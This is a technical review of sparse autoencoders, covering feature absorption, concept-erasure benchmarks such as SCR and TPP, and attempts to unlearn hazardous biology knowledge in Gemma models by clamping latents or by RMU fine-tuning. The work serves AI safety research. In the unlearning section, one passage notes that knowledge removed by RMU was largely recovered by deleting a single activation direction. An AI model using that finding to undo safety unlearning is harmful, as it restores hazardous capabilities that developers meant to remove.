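The absorption rate is 0.25 (1 in 4), while the average fractional score is 0.65. In this example, the fractional score is also the share of the concept that would remain after zeroing the main latents (26 of the original 40 units), so it is more useful for judging zero ablation.

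The new score no longer tests whether the model uses what the other latents contribute. It can also count chance overlap as absorption, which makes low scores hard to interpret. The method can require a minimum alignment with the probe, but Karvonen and colleagues set the minimum so low that any latent with a positive contribution counts. Suppose the main latents supply 9.5 of the 10 units, and twenty unrelated latents happen to overlap slightly with the probe and add 0.05 each. The score is then 1/10.5, or about 0.10, although nothing has been absorbed.

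### Sparsity, width and different models

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, the rate was higher when the SAE was sparser or wider. They saw no clear pattern across layers, but the rate varied widely from letter to letter.

Karvonen and colleagues found the same two trends with the fractional score, in SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 between 20 and 1,000. Chance overlap probably doesn't explain the effect of sparsity. It should raise the score as the L0 rises and more latents fire, but the score fell. The toy experiments left open whether absorption depends on a tight limit on active latents. These results partly answer that question, since a looser limit reduced absorption in these models.

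The scores got worse as the SAEs widened from about 4,000 latents to 16,000 and 65,000, though only slightly for the Matryoshka design. All the SAEs were trained on the same amount of data, so the wider ones had less data per latent, and incomplete training might explain some of the difference. Either way, width involves a trade-off for deletion, because a wider SAE is more likely to have a latent for a narrow subject that someone wants to remove, but its latents for broad subjects are less complete.

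Using SAEBench's evaluations, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, and 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE. The BatchTopK SAE also used three latents per letter on average. If the 0.49 is the fractional score, it means that other latents supplied about half of the letter information on average, not that the main latents failed to fire on half of the words.

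Absorption also occurs in SAEs trained on models other than Gemma and by methods other than Google DeepMind's. Chanin and colleagues trained their own SAEs on the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They trained SAEs with an L1 penalty for both models and TopK SAEs for Llama, and found absorption in all three sets.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured first-letter absorption in an existing SAE at layer 8 of a larger model, Mistral 7B. Full absorption, in which all the main latents are below an activation threshold and another latent carries a substantial part of the letter, occurred on 17.0% of words. The average fractional absorption score was 66.1%. Chance overlap may account for part of that gap, but partial absorption seems to be more common than full absorption in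 this SAE. If so, zeroing the main latents would affect most words but still leave much of the letter information in place.

Very small models are harder to assess. Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns in Pythia-160M, and suggest that a model this small represents spelling too weakly for the test to work well. All these measures start from a probe, so they provide little information about a concept that the model barely represents.

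### Concepts other than first letters

Most of this evidence concerns spelling, which may be unusually prone to absorption because its concepts are strictly nested. Bussmann and colleagues found a similar gap in a concept based on meaning. They trained SAEs of several sizes on a four-layer model that had learned from TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fires on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent doesn't fire on "Lily" or "Sue", which each have their own latent. Using the general latent to delete the concept "female" from the larger SAE would therefore miss both names. But this is a single example that the researchers selected, and they report only when the latents fire. They don't include an ablation like the one for "short", so we can only infer that the "Lily"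 latent supplies the female direction and that the model uses it.

Dalili and Mahdavi tested concepts defined by meaning more systematically, using ten families of words: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. They took the words from ordinary text and measured SAEs at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents and an L0 of 120. Among three designs that give each latent one decoder direction (TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka), the lowest average fractional absorption score on the families was 46.4%, and the other two scores were above 50%. The lowest full absorption score on first letters was 21.4%. One design's family scores had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across three training runs, so small differences between designs are unreliable. Still, in all three designs, a large share of a family's representation lay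 outside its main latents.

The cause may not be the same as in the "short" case. Dalili and Mahdavi argue that some concepts occupy several dimensions instead of one direction. The months, for instance, form a ring in Mistral 7B's activations, and a ring needs two dimensions. If only one latent can fire for each month, each latent can represent only a short stretch of the ring accurately, and the SAE needs many of them. More generally, suppose a concept spans $d$ dimensions and its activations have length $t$. If at most $k$ latents can fire for it, with $k$ smaller than $d$, they prove that keeping the error below a small $\varepsilon$ requires a number of latents

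$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. With two dimensions and one active latent, halving the permitted error doubles this minimum. With three dimensions and one active latent, it quadruples. If $d$ latents can fire together, $d$ latents are enough. The proof assumes that the concept varies freely in all its dimensions, at least within some region, which a list of twelve months does only roughly.

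This kind of splitting can occur without a parent-child relationship. In Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that respond to the names of months. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the group's activation on those names. Some of the absorption they measured in word families may therefore be a multi-dimensional concept split across latents. Either way, the concept would be hard to delete, because a few latents would not contain all of it. The families are also only short lists of names. None of these measurements covers a body of knowledge such as virology, which involves relations between many words across whole passages.

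### Hard and soft absorption in image models

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) study SAEs trained on visual data and distinguish two forms of absorption. In hard absorption, the child latent fires and the parent latent doesn't. In soft absorption, both fire, but the parent fires more weakly as the child fires more strongly.

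The partially absorbing encoder from the toy models would behave this way. Its parent latent has weights $p - \delta c$, so it fires at $a - \delta b$ when the parent concept is present at strength $a$ and the child at strength $b$. If the child latent supplies the missing part, zeroing the parent latent removes the least of the parent concept where the child is most prominent. For example, zeroing a "bird" latent would remove the least of "bird" from the clearest pictures of a chicken.

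The researchers had no labels to tell them which latents were parents, so they inferred the hierarchy from the activations. They treated one latent as the parent of another if it fired on about 90% of the inputs on which the other fired, giving more weight to inputs where the child was strong. They then measured two things for each pair or family:

- how often the parent fired at least as strongly as the child when both were active
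- whether the parent's activation rose and fell with that of its strongest child

An ordinary TopK SAE with 6,144 latents, trained on images encoded by the vision-language model CLIP, produced a hierarchy of about 2,120 latents in 225 families. Parents and children were often semantically related, but both measures were low. Parent and child activations were positively correlated on average, but many families had a negative correlation, which is the sign of soft absorption. The pattern was similar for two other image encoders. Matryoshka SAEs reduced hard absorption more than soft absorption.

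These results can't show how common hard absorption is. When a child latent has completely absorbed its parent, the two never fire together, so the method doesn't identify them as parent and child. The evidence for soft absorption is weaker than the evidence from "short", because Grandien and colleagues did not test whether the child's decoder direction contains the parent's and did not ablate either latent. Strong child activation and weak parent activation may sometimes be correct because, as they point out, a model can be more confident that a picture shows an egg than that the egg came from a chicken.

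## Ablation tests: removing a concept from a classifier's input

Ablation tests show how removing a concept is affected when its main latents miss part of it, which absorption measures quantify. Researchers zero a chosen set of latents, pass the edited activation to a classifier, and check whether the classifier can no longer detect the target concept but can still detect the others.

These tests set latents to zero, which is stricter than clamping them to negative values. Suppose ten latents each add 1 unit along a concept direction, and a model's behaviour changes once the total falls below 5. Zeroing two of them leaves 8 units, so the behaviour stays the same. Clamping the same two at −5 removes 6 units each and brings the total to −2. The behaviour changes, although the other eight latents still add 1 unit each. Zeroing requires finding six latents to change the behaviour and all ten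 to remove the concept.

### Removing a spurious correlation

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced two tests based on zeroing latents, which SAEBench later adopted. One of them, spurious correlation removal (SCR), starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on something irrelevant. SCR automates SHIFT, an earlier method in which a person inspects the latents behind a classifier's answers and switches off the irrelevant ones.

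The standard example uses Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies with labels for occupation and gender. The test has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on the model's activations for male professors and female nurses only. It can tell the two groups apart by profession, by gender or by a mix of both.
2. Train a separate probe to predict gender, the attribute to remove.
3. Rank the SAE's latents by their contribution to the gender probe, and zero the top *n*.
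4. Run the original classifier, with its weights unchanged, on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses. Measure how often it gets the profession right.

The ranking in step 3 gives latent $i$ the score

$$I_i = (d_i \cdot w)\,(\bar f_i^{\text{ female}} - \bar f_i^{\text{ male}})$$

where $w$ is the gender probe's weights and $\bar f_i$ is the latent's average activation on biographies of each gender. A latent ranks high, by absolute value, if its decoder direction lies along the probe and it fires more on one gender than on the other.

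This ranking tends to miss absorbing latents. Suppose a general "female" latent fires at 5 on half of the women's biographies, and a latent for one first name fires at 10 on one in 500. If neither fires on men's biographies, the difference in average activation between women's and men's biographies is 2.5 for the general latent and 0.02 for the name latent. The name latent will rank far below the general one, even if it carries all of the gender direction on the biographies where it fires.

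The SCR score compares the classifier's accuracy on profession after the ablation, $A_{\text{abl}}$, with its accuracy before, $A_{\text{base}}$, and with that of a classifier trained directly on profession, $A_{\text{oracle}}$:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

In Pythia-70M, a very small model, the biased classifier's answers matched profession 72% of the time and gender 77%. With the best SAE, zeroing gender latents raised the match with profession to 91% and lowered the match with gender to 52%, close to chance. If a classifier trained directly on profession reached 95%, the score would be 0.19/0.23, or about 0.83.

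The two starting accuracies can't both be high. When the biased classifier reads about a female professor, its answer can match her profession or her gender, but not both, so on balanced data the two accuracies average at most 75%. In Gemma-2-2B the classifier relied mostly on profession, and its answers matched profession 86% of the time and gender 64%. Karvonen and colleagues therefore reversed the test and removed profession. The match with gender rose to 83%, but the match with profession fell only to 65%, so the classifier was still using some information about profession. For architects and journalists, the match with profession fell from 80% to 55%, which is nearly complete removal. These are the best results from any SAE they tested.

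An SCR score can be low because the ablation misses some gender latents, so gender still skews the classifier's predictions, or because the zeroed latents also carry profession, so the classifier loses information it needs. The score combines completeness and isolation, so it doesn't show which one failed. A high score shows that this classifier has stopped relying on gender. But the test never trains a new probe on the edited activations, so it doesn't rule out that a new classifier could still detect gender in them.

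### Separating several classes

Unlike SCR, which needs data with two attributes that a researcher can make coincide, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs only a set of classes, such as five professions. Researchers train one probe per class to distinguish it from the rest. They rank the latents for each class with the same formula, but keep only those that count in favour of the class. They then zero one class's latents at a time and measure every probe's accuracy.

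Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$ before any ablation, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after zeroing the latents for class $i$. The score is the average damage to the intended probes minus the average damage to the others:

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i = j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

SAEBench writes both subtractions in the reverse order, which would give a good SAE a negative score, but its published scores are positive and consistent with the order used here.

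The table gives invented accuracies for three professions.

| Latents zeroed | Accountant probe | Architect probe | Dentist probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Accountant | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Architect | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Dentist | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The intended probes lose 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10 in accuracy, an average of 0.20. The six other drops average 0.02, so the TPP score is 0.18. The dentist probe still has an accuracy of 0.84 after its own latents are zeroed, which suggests that other latents carry much of the information that identifies a dentist. The accountant latents are less well isolated, because zeroing them also lowers the architect probe's accuracy by 0.04.

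### Wider SAEs and larger ablation sets

SAEBench applies both tests to over 200 SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues trained seven architectures at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, over a wide range of sparsities, on one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. For SCR they used four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, with the sentiment of the review in place of gender. They zeroed sets of 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 latents, and based their main results on 20, few enough for a person to reasonably inspect. After each ablation they added back the SAE's reconstruction error.

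For most architectures on Gemma-2-2B, SCR got worse as the SAEs got wider. Matryoshka SAEs, which had the highest SCR and TPP scores at typical sparsities, generally improved with width. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million latents and include some trained on the larger Gemma-2-9B, both SCR and TPP declined with width.

Karvonen and colleagues suggested that splitting or absorption caused the lower scores of wider SAEs. A wider SAE might replace one "nurse" latent with several narrower ones, so a set of 20 latents would hold less of the concept. They also considered a simpler explanation, that 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger SAE. To check this, they compared the two larger widths at every set size from 5 to 500. Most architectures still scored lower at the greater width.

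This check doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because it removes the same number of latents from both SAEs. The explanations also overlap, because the share of latents removed matters only if gender has split across more latents in the wider SAE. If gender had a single latent at both widths, zeroing 20 latents would remove it from either SAE.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured SCR five times on each of two Gemma Scope SAEs from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. The table shows the average scores, which allow a comparison by share.

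| Latents zeroed | SCR, 16,000 latents | SCR, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.215 | 0.114 |
| 10 | 0.287 | 0.174 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.263 |
| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 |
| 500 | 0.302 | 0.351 |

With 20 latents zeroed in each SAE, the wider one scores much lower. But 20 latents out of 65,000 is about the same share as 5 out of 16,000, and at that share the wider SAE scores higher, 0.263 to 0.215. For sets of up to 50 latents, the wider SAE needs roughly three times as many to reach the same score, and by 100 the two score about the same. Ordinary splitting would produce this pattern. Someone deleting a concept from a wide SAE would have to find and check more latents, but could remove about as much of the concept as with a narrow one.

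By contrast, the wider SAE still scored lower on TPP with 500 latents zeroed (0.345 versus 0.400). A lasting gap is closer to what absorption would produce, since the ranking puts narrow absorbing latents so low that even a large set may miss them. Poor isolation could also cause the gap, and comparing one pair of SAEs isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Neither SAE scores above 0.41 on SCR, so the ablations close less than half of the gap to a classifier trained on the right attribute. The narrower SAE's score falls when more than 50 latents are ablated, probably because the additional latents also carry the attribute that the classifier should keep.

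### Results that splitting and absorption don't explain

Karvonen and colleagues didn't measure splitting or absorption for professions or gender. Their evidence for a link is that first-letter absorption and SCR both get worse with width in most architectures. In ReLU SAEs, however, SCR scores improved from 16,000 to 65,000 latents, although absorption scores got worse. These SAEs had the lowest SCR scores to begin with, so they may have gained more from the extra latents than they lost to absorption. If so, absorption isn't the main influence on their SCR scores.

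TPP scores were highest for SAEs with an L0 above 400, which are far denser than those researchers normally use. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that sparser SAEs have to merge several concepts into each latent. That fits the theory of composition, and absorption also decreases as L0 rises. However, SCR scores don't show the same pattern, even though SCR uses almost the same ranking and the same edit. If merging or absorption limited both scores, both should improve with more active latents.

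A result from the 2024 paper suggests that a high L0 can raise TPP without isolating any concept better. Karvonen and colleagues found that an untrained SAE with random weights did relatively well on TPP when they didn't filter its latents for interpretability. They attribute this to its L0 of about 9,000, on activations with only 2,304 dimensions. None of its latents has learned to represent a profession, but so many are active that the ranking can probably pick out a group whose directions happen to add up to roughly the probe's direction, and zeroing that group lowers the probe's accuracy.

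The results also depend on the language model. Pythia-160M didn't show the same SCR and TPP patterns, and Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage on SCR with it. Karvonen and colleagues think the model is too small, which is also how they explain its absorption scores. That is plausible, but they found the SCR pattern only in the Gemma family.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained SAEs on a version of Pythia-1B with random weights. These SAEs scored higher on TPP than SAEs from the trained model, though lower on SCR. They warn against comparing TPP across models, because probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy. But a probe that starts lower has less accuracy to lose, so this doesn't obviously explain the higher score. A random network still passes along some information about which words are in the text, and its probes may depend on a few words, such as "dental", that are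 easy to remove. If so, a high TPP score can reflect the removal of a few words instead of the concept of a profession.

### Checking the tests against known features

Chanin, who is also an author of SAEBench, tested SCR and TPP on artificial activations that combined 16,384 known feature directions. About two thirds of the features belonged to hierarchies in which a child could appear only with its parent, so the conditions for absorption were present. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, covering five architectures and seven levels of sparsity, and compared their scores with two measures of quality:

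- how closely each decoder direction matched a true feature
- how reliably each latent fired when its feature was present

The table shows the rank correlation between each test and the match of decoder directions. A good test should be close to +1.

| Latents zeroed | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 | −0.03 |
| 100 | −0.15 | +0.46 |
| 500 | −0.64 | +0.60 |

SCR scores rose with SAE quality when the test zeroed 10 latents, but with 500 zeroed, better SAEs tended to score lower. TPP scores didn't correlate with quality at 10 latents and correlated moderately at 500. They correlated negatively with the reliability of firing at every set size. As a control, Chanin ran TPP on rarer features that the SAEs weren't expected to have latents for. With 10 latents zeroed, the correlation for these features was +0.42, higher than for the features that the SAEs could represent.

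Chanin also built a perfect SAE by hand, using 4,096 of the true features as its latents. With 10 latents zeroed, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs beat it on SCR, possibly because of the number of latents zeroed. Each concept in this test consisted of one or two features, so the perfect SAE represented it with one or two latents, and at least eight of the ten zeroed latents were unrelated to the concept. Zeroing 500 deletes about an eighth of the dictionary. An SAE that spreads each concept over many latents loses less unrelated information, so it can score higher.

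Even with 10 latents, the correlation between SCR and quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often features appeared in the data and how much their strength varied. Each variation involved only five trained SAEs.

The tests also gave odd results on real SAEs as they trained on Gemma-2-2B. With 50 or more latents zeroed, TPP fell during training in all four SAEs that Chanin followed for 1.5 billion tokens. With 10 latents zeroed, SCR fell in the two BatchTopK SAEs but not in the two Matryoshka SAEs. The 2024 paper had treated improvement during training as a sign that the tests worked, but its SAEs trained on only 200 million tokens, and most of the improvement came in the first 20 million.

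Chanin takes the decline as clear evidence that the tests are faulty, but absorption could also explain it. If absorption lowers the loss, longer training could produce more of it and make an SAE worse for deletion while its reconstruction improves. The different behaviour of the Matryoshka SAEs would fit this, since they show less absorption. This is speculation because Chanin didn't measure absorption in these SAEs, and it can't explain why a perfect SAE would score worse than 11 imperfect ones.

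Random variation makes small differences even harder to trust. When Chanin repeated TPP on one Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds, zeroing 10 latents each time, the standard deviation was 39% of the average score, compared with about 4% for SCR. The tests can still detect a broken SAE. Shuffling a working SAE's decoder directions, so that each latent added the wrong direction, cut SCR from 0.208 to about zero and TPP from 0.046 to 0.004. Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using both tests to compare SAEs.

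This weakens the argument from width, more for large sets of latents than for small ones. The main SAEBench result used 20 latents, and at that size SCR still correlated positively with quality in the main artificial dataset. The evidence from larger sets, meant to rule out the simpler explanation, comes partly from sizes at which the correlation was negative, so a wide SAE that scores lower with 500 latents zeroed could be the cleaner one. However, all 35 artificial SAEs had the same width, so Chanin didn't test comparisons between widths directly, and a real profession may involve far more than two features. The finding that wider SAEs show more absorption of first letters doesn't depend on SCR or TPP, and Chanin didn't audit the measure behind it.

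### Full masking and partial suppression

SCR and TPP zero a latent whenever it fires. If a latent responds to several concepts at different strengths, reducing its activation without zeroing it might remove a concept with less damage. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared zeroing, which they call full masking, with four kinds of partial suppression. They used five datasets covering parts of speech, named entities, news topics, emotions and encyclopedia categories, and measured the language model's own answers instead of a separate probe's.

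Their new method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), reduces each activation by an amount that depends on its strength. Suppose a latent fires at about 40 on nouns and about 90 on verbs. To remove nouns, APP estimates the probability $\pi(f)$ that an activation of strength $f$ came from a noun, assuming all concepts are equally likely beforehand, and replaces $f$ with $(1 - \pi(f))f$. Values near 40 shrink almost to zero and values near 90 hardly change, whereas full masking would set both to zero. An older method, AURA, multiplies all of a latent's activations by one factor, which depends on how well the latent separates the target concept from the others.

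The table shows the effect of removing one part of speech at a time from Gemma-2-2B, using an SAE with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 93. The last column is the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text. Adaptive dampening, another partial method, weakens an activation according to its distance from the concept's average.

| Method | Accuracy lost on the target | Average accuracy lost on the others | Difference | Rise in perplexity |
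|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full masking | 0.676 | 0.676 | 0 | 1.71 |
| Adaptive dampening | 0.675 | 0.579 | 0.095 | 0.53 |
| AURA | 0.615 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.36 |
| APP | 0.581 | 0.278 | 0.302 | 0.34 |

Full masking removed the target at least as thoroughly as the other methods, but it damaged the other parts of speech just as much. The same SAE did far better with news topics, where full masking lowered the target's score by 0.674 and the other topics' scores by only 0.071, narrowly the best margin of any method. Across the four Gemma SAEs and five datasets, though, full masking came last on 36 of 40 measures of selectivity, half based on accuracy and half on the model's confidence. It also raised perplexity the most in every case. In an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, it raised perplexity by 3.1 to 31.0, while APP raised it by 1.3 to 7.1.

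Zeroing (full masking) also gained little from the SAE. It was more selective on SAE latents than on the model's original neurons in only 19 of 40 comparisons, compared with 38 for APP and all 40 for AURA.

Part of the advantage of APP and AURA may come from which latents they edit. Full masking and adaptive dampening change only the latents that activate most strongly for the target, without considering whether those latents also matter to other concepts. APP and AURA draw on a wider set and use the activations for every concept. Adaptive dampening is therefore the fairer comparison with full masking. For the SAE in the table, its effect on accuracy was more selective than full masking's on three datasets and less selective on two. It raised perplexity less on all five, so weakening the latents instead of zeroing them seems to harm the model's general ability less.

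None of the methods would remove a typical absorbing latent, because Fereidouni and colleagues excluded any SAE latent that fired on less than 10% of a concept's examples. That threshold would exclude a latent for a single word or name. Accuracy on the target concept still fell sharply, so the model didn't depend on those narrow latents to recognise most examples. The averages don't show whether the examples still classified correctly were the absorbed ones.

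Width had the opposite effect here from the one in SAEBench. With APP, the confidence-based measure was better in the SAEs with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000 on every dataset. Full masking was also more selective by accuracy in the wider SAEs, except on parts of speech, where the difference was zero or close to it at both widths. The wider SAEs were also sparser, so width may not be the whole reason. Fereidouni and colleagues selected a percentage of the dictionary's latents for full masking, so they could zero more of them in a wider SAE. The wider SAE also did better in Chanin's figures when the comparison allowed for its size.

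## Unlearning experiments in language models

SCR and TPP pass an edited activation to a small classifier, whereas unlearning experiments pass it through the rest of the language model and check whether the model can still answer questions about the unwanted subject. Much of this work builds on Farrell and colleagues, who tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons from two small Google chat models.

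### The questions and the choice of latents

Farrell and colleagues tested unlearning on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology. Gemma-2b-it answered 44% correctly, where guessing would give about 25%. To exclude lucky guesses, they asked each question with its four options in all 24 possible orders and kept only the questions that the model always got right. That left 172 questions for gemma-2b-it and 522 for the newer gemma-2-2b-it.

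They measured side effects by testing the model's accuracy on history, geography, computer science and human aging questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, with the same filter applied. They also measured how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary web text.

The filter excludes lucky guesses, but a model can still pass it by using cues in the answer options. The longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP-Bio questions. For 39 of the 172 questions, gemma-2b-it chose the right option in every ordering of the options even when the prompt left out the question itself. A model could start getting those 39 questions wrong without losing any knowledge of biology.

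To choose latents, the researchers ran the SAE on a "forget" set of text about the hazardous subject and a "retain" set of Wikipedia text. They discarded latents that fired on more than a fixed share of the retain tokens, such as 1%, and ranked the rest by how often they fired on the forget set. Like the ranking in SCR, this ranking favours general latents over narrow ones that may have absorbed part of a concept.

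### One latent at different strengths

Latent 9163, in layer 9 of the 18-layer model gemma-2b-it, fires on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Farrell and colleagues tested it on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, where it fires mainly on the correct answer, option A. They set its activation to lower and lower values wherever it fired.

| Value of latent 9163 | Effect on the model |
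|---|---|
| 0 | Still chooses A, with a probability above 0.99 |
| −5 | Very little change |
| −10 to −15 | A loses probability to C |
| −18 to −20 | Chooses C, with a probability above 0.99 |
| Below −20 | Same answer, but growing errors on web text |

Accuracy on the MMLU questions didn't fall until the clamp passed −30. Across the 24 possible orders of the answer options, the clamp made the model fail on 19 and get 5 right, no more than the 6 expected from guessing. For other latents and questions, the number of failures ranged from 2 to 24.

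Clamping the latent at −20 changed the model's answer, but this doesn't look much like deletion. The latent never fired above 10.88 in a large sample of WMDP text, so the clamp moves the activation at least 2.8 times as far as zeroing does. It also gives the latent a negative value, which an SAE's activations never take naturally. A model that had lost the knowledge might be expected to guess, as Farrell and colleagues point out, but this one became almost certain of a wrong answer.

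### Several latents compared with fine-tuning

The researchers clamped 10, 20 or 50 latents at layer 3 of gemma-2-2b-it to unlearn more questions. They compared the results with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model's weights at three layers. One RMU loss term pushes the activations on hazardous text toward a random direction, and a second keeps the activations on Wikipedia text close to their original values.

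Clamping could lower WMDP-Bio accuracy about as far as RMU, but it reduced MMLU accuracy more. It harmed the model's prediction of web text less than RMU did. Clamping ten latents harmed this prediction less than clamping 20 or 50, and using more latents brought no clear benefit on MMLU. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the way researchers edit them would have to improve before the method could match fine-tuning.

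RMU does not delete knowledge cleanly either. After RMU, gemma-2b-it answered "A" to 62% of the questions, up from 25%, so the training probably disrupted how the model answers test questions. Arditi and Chughtai, whom Farrell and colleagues cite, recovered a significant part of an RMU model's knowledge by removing one direction from its activations.

Arditi and Chughtai suggested that RMU teaches a model to detect hazardous prompts and then overwrite its own activations with a large vector. Clamping might work in the same way, with the encoder detecting the prompts and the decoder adding a disruptive vector. To test this, Farrell and colleagues kept the original latents as triggers but clamped randomly chosen latents, so that the added vector was unrelated to biology. This unlearned much less in gemma-2-2b-it and did more damage on web text, but it unlearned just as well in gemma-2b-it.

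The directions therefore mattered in one model but apparently not in the other, gemma-2b-it. Latent 9163 belongs to gemma-2b-it, so its effect on the bat question may have come from the size of the push rather than its direction. The control used a group of latents from the same SAE, so it doesn't show whether this is true of 9163 alone. When the researchers clamped other latents that fired on the question, only the biology-related ones changed the answer with few side effects. But the side effects could have been few because biology latents rarely fire on other subjects, where a disruptive push would do harm.

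### Why zeroing might fail

Farrell and colleagues did not measure absorption or splitting, so neither is an established cause of their results. However, predictions follow from each, and also from explanations unrelated to how the SAE divides concepts.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) gives a simple model of splitting. A latent with direction $d$ and activation $z$ becomes several latents with the same direction, each of which fires on its own part $A_i$ of the inputs:

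$$z\,d = \sum_i (z\,\mathbf{1}_{A_i})\,d$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{A_i}$ is 1 for inputs in $A_i$ and 0 otherwise. Zeroing one of these latents removes the concept completely from the inputs in its set $A_i$ and leaves it in all others. Under complete absorption, as in the worked deletion example, neither zeroing nor clamping the general latent has any effect on inputs where the narrower concept is present.

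Another possible cause is the SAE's reconstruction error. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) notes that editing latents cannot change this error. In gemma-2-2b-it, replacing activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.89, so the reconstructions leave out information the model uses. Whether that includes any of the relevant biology is unknown.

The model might also store the same knowledge in other layers or at other tokens. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) cites such redundancy to explain why zeroing four latents failed to remove an unwanted behaviour that a model had learned from warnings against it. The behaviour still occurred at a rate of 88%, whereas fine-tuning the model with those latents held at zero reduced the rate to 0%. But amplifying the latents had no significant effect either. They may have accompanied the behaviour without causing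 it, in which case zeroing them would fail even without redundancy.

| Explanation | Where the rest of the concept is | What should remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | In latents that fire on other inputs | Zeroing all of those latents |
| Absorption | In latents for narrower concepts | Zeroing those too, which also removes the narrower concepts |
| Reconstruction error | In the part of the activation that the SAE misses | Subtracting the concept direction from the whole activation |
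| Redundant storage | In other layers or at other tokens | Editing those places too, or changing the weights |

On the bat question, latent 9163 fires on the correct answer, yet zeroing it there has no noticeable effect. Partial absorption could explain this, as could reconstruction error, redundant storage, or related latents on the question's other tokens. Complete absorption on that token could not, because the latent wouldn't fire there at all. Splitting into latents that never fire together couldn't explain it either, because whichever latent fired on that token would carry the whole concept there. Zeroing a whole family of related latents would help separate the remaining explanations, but the paper bases its conclusion that zeroing is ineffective on this single latent.

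The model may also make little use of the latent. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) tested two published Gemma latents linked to whether the model responds that it doesn't know an answer. The test used 148 pairs of questions, each with one that the model could answer and one that it couldn't. Swapping a latent's values within each pair reproduced only 12% of the normal difference in behaviour for one latent and 5% for the other. Removing the latents eliminated 7% and 20% of it, respectively. Only raising a latent above its natural range clearly increased the rate of "don't know" answers. By contrast, a group of latents for grammatical agreement reproduced nearly all of the natural effect in the same kind of test. Researchers can therefore steer a model with a latent that has little effect in normal operation, and zeroing such a latent would change little, however cleanly it represented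 its concept.

Zeroing a latent doesn't always fail in language models. In a course project described in the post *sparse autoencoder feature ablation for unlearning*, ablating one Harry Potter latent in the last layer of Gemma-2-2b significantly worsened the model's answers about the books. But the last layer comes right before the output, so the ablation may have kept the model from producing the relevant words without removing its knowledge of the books.

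Side effects also have rival explanations. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) reports that when a model learned unwanted and wanted facts from the same passage, unlearning tended to remove both at a similar rate. The model's own geometry can cause the same problem. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, consider a linear edit that removes one direction completely and leaves another exactly as it was. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of $\rho$, the edit must stretch some activations by a factor of at least

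$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

For $\rho = 0.9$ the factor is 2.3, and for exactly opposite directions no such edit exists. A perfect SAE would not remove this difficulty, because the overlap is in the model.

### Using latents as detectors

Several later methods get better results from ordinary SAEs by requiring less of the latents. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko et al., 2025) tests two changes on gemma-2-2b, using an existing SAE at layer 7. "Clamp Prime" acts on a latent only if it fires above a small threshold. When any biology latent fires strongly enough, "Refusal Clamp" instead clamps a different latent, one that an automatic labelling tool associates with refusals.

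| Method | Accuracy on all WMDP-Bio questions | Accuracy on MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Both methods unlearned slightly more than RMU but did more damage to general knowledge. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also favours the two methods. The researchers chose their latents by contrasting hazardous with safe biology, whereas their RMU models learned from Wikipedia text what knowledge to keep and may have treated all biology as dangerous.

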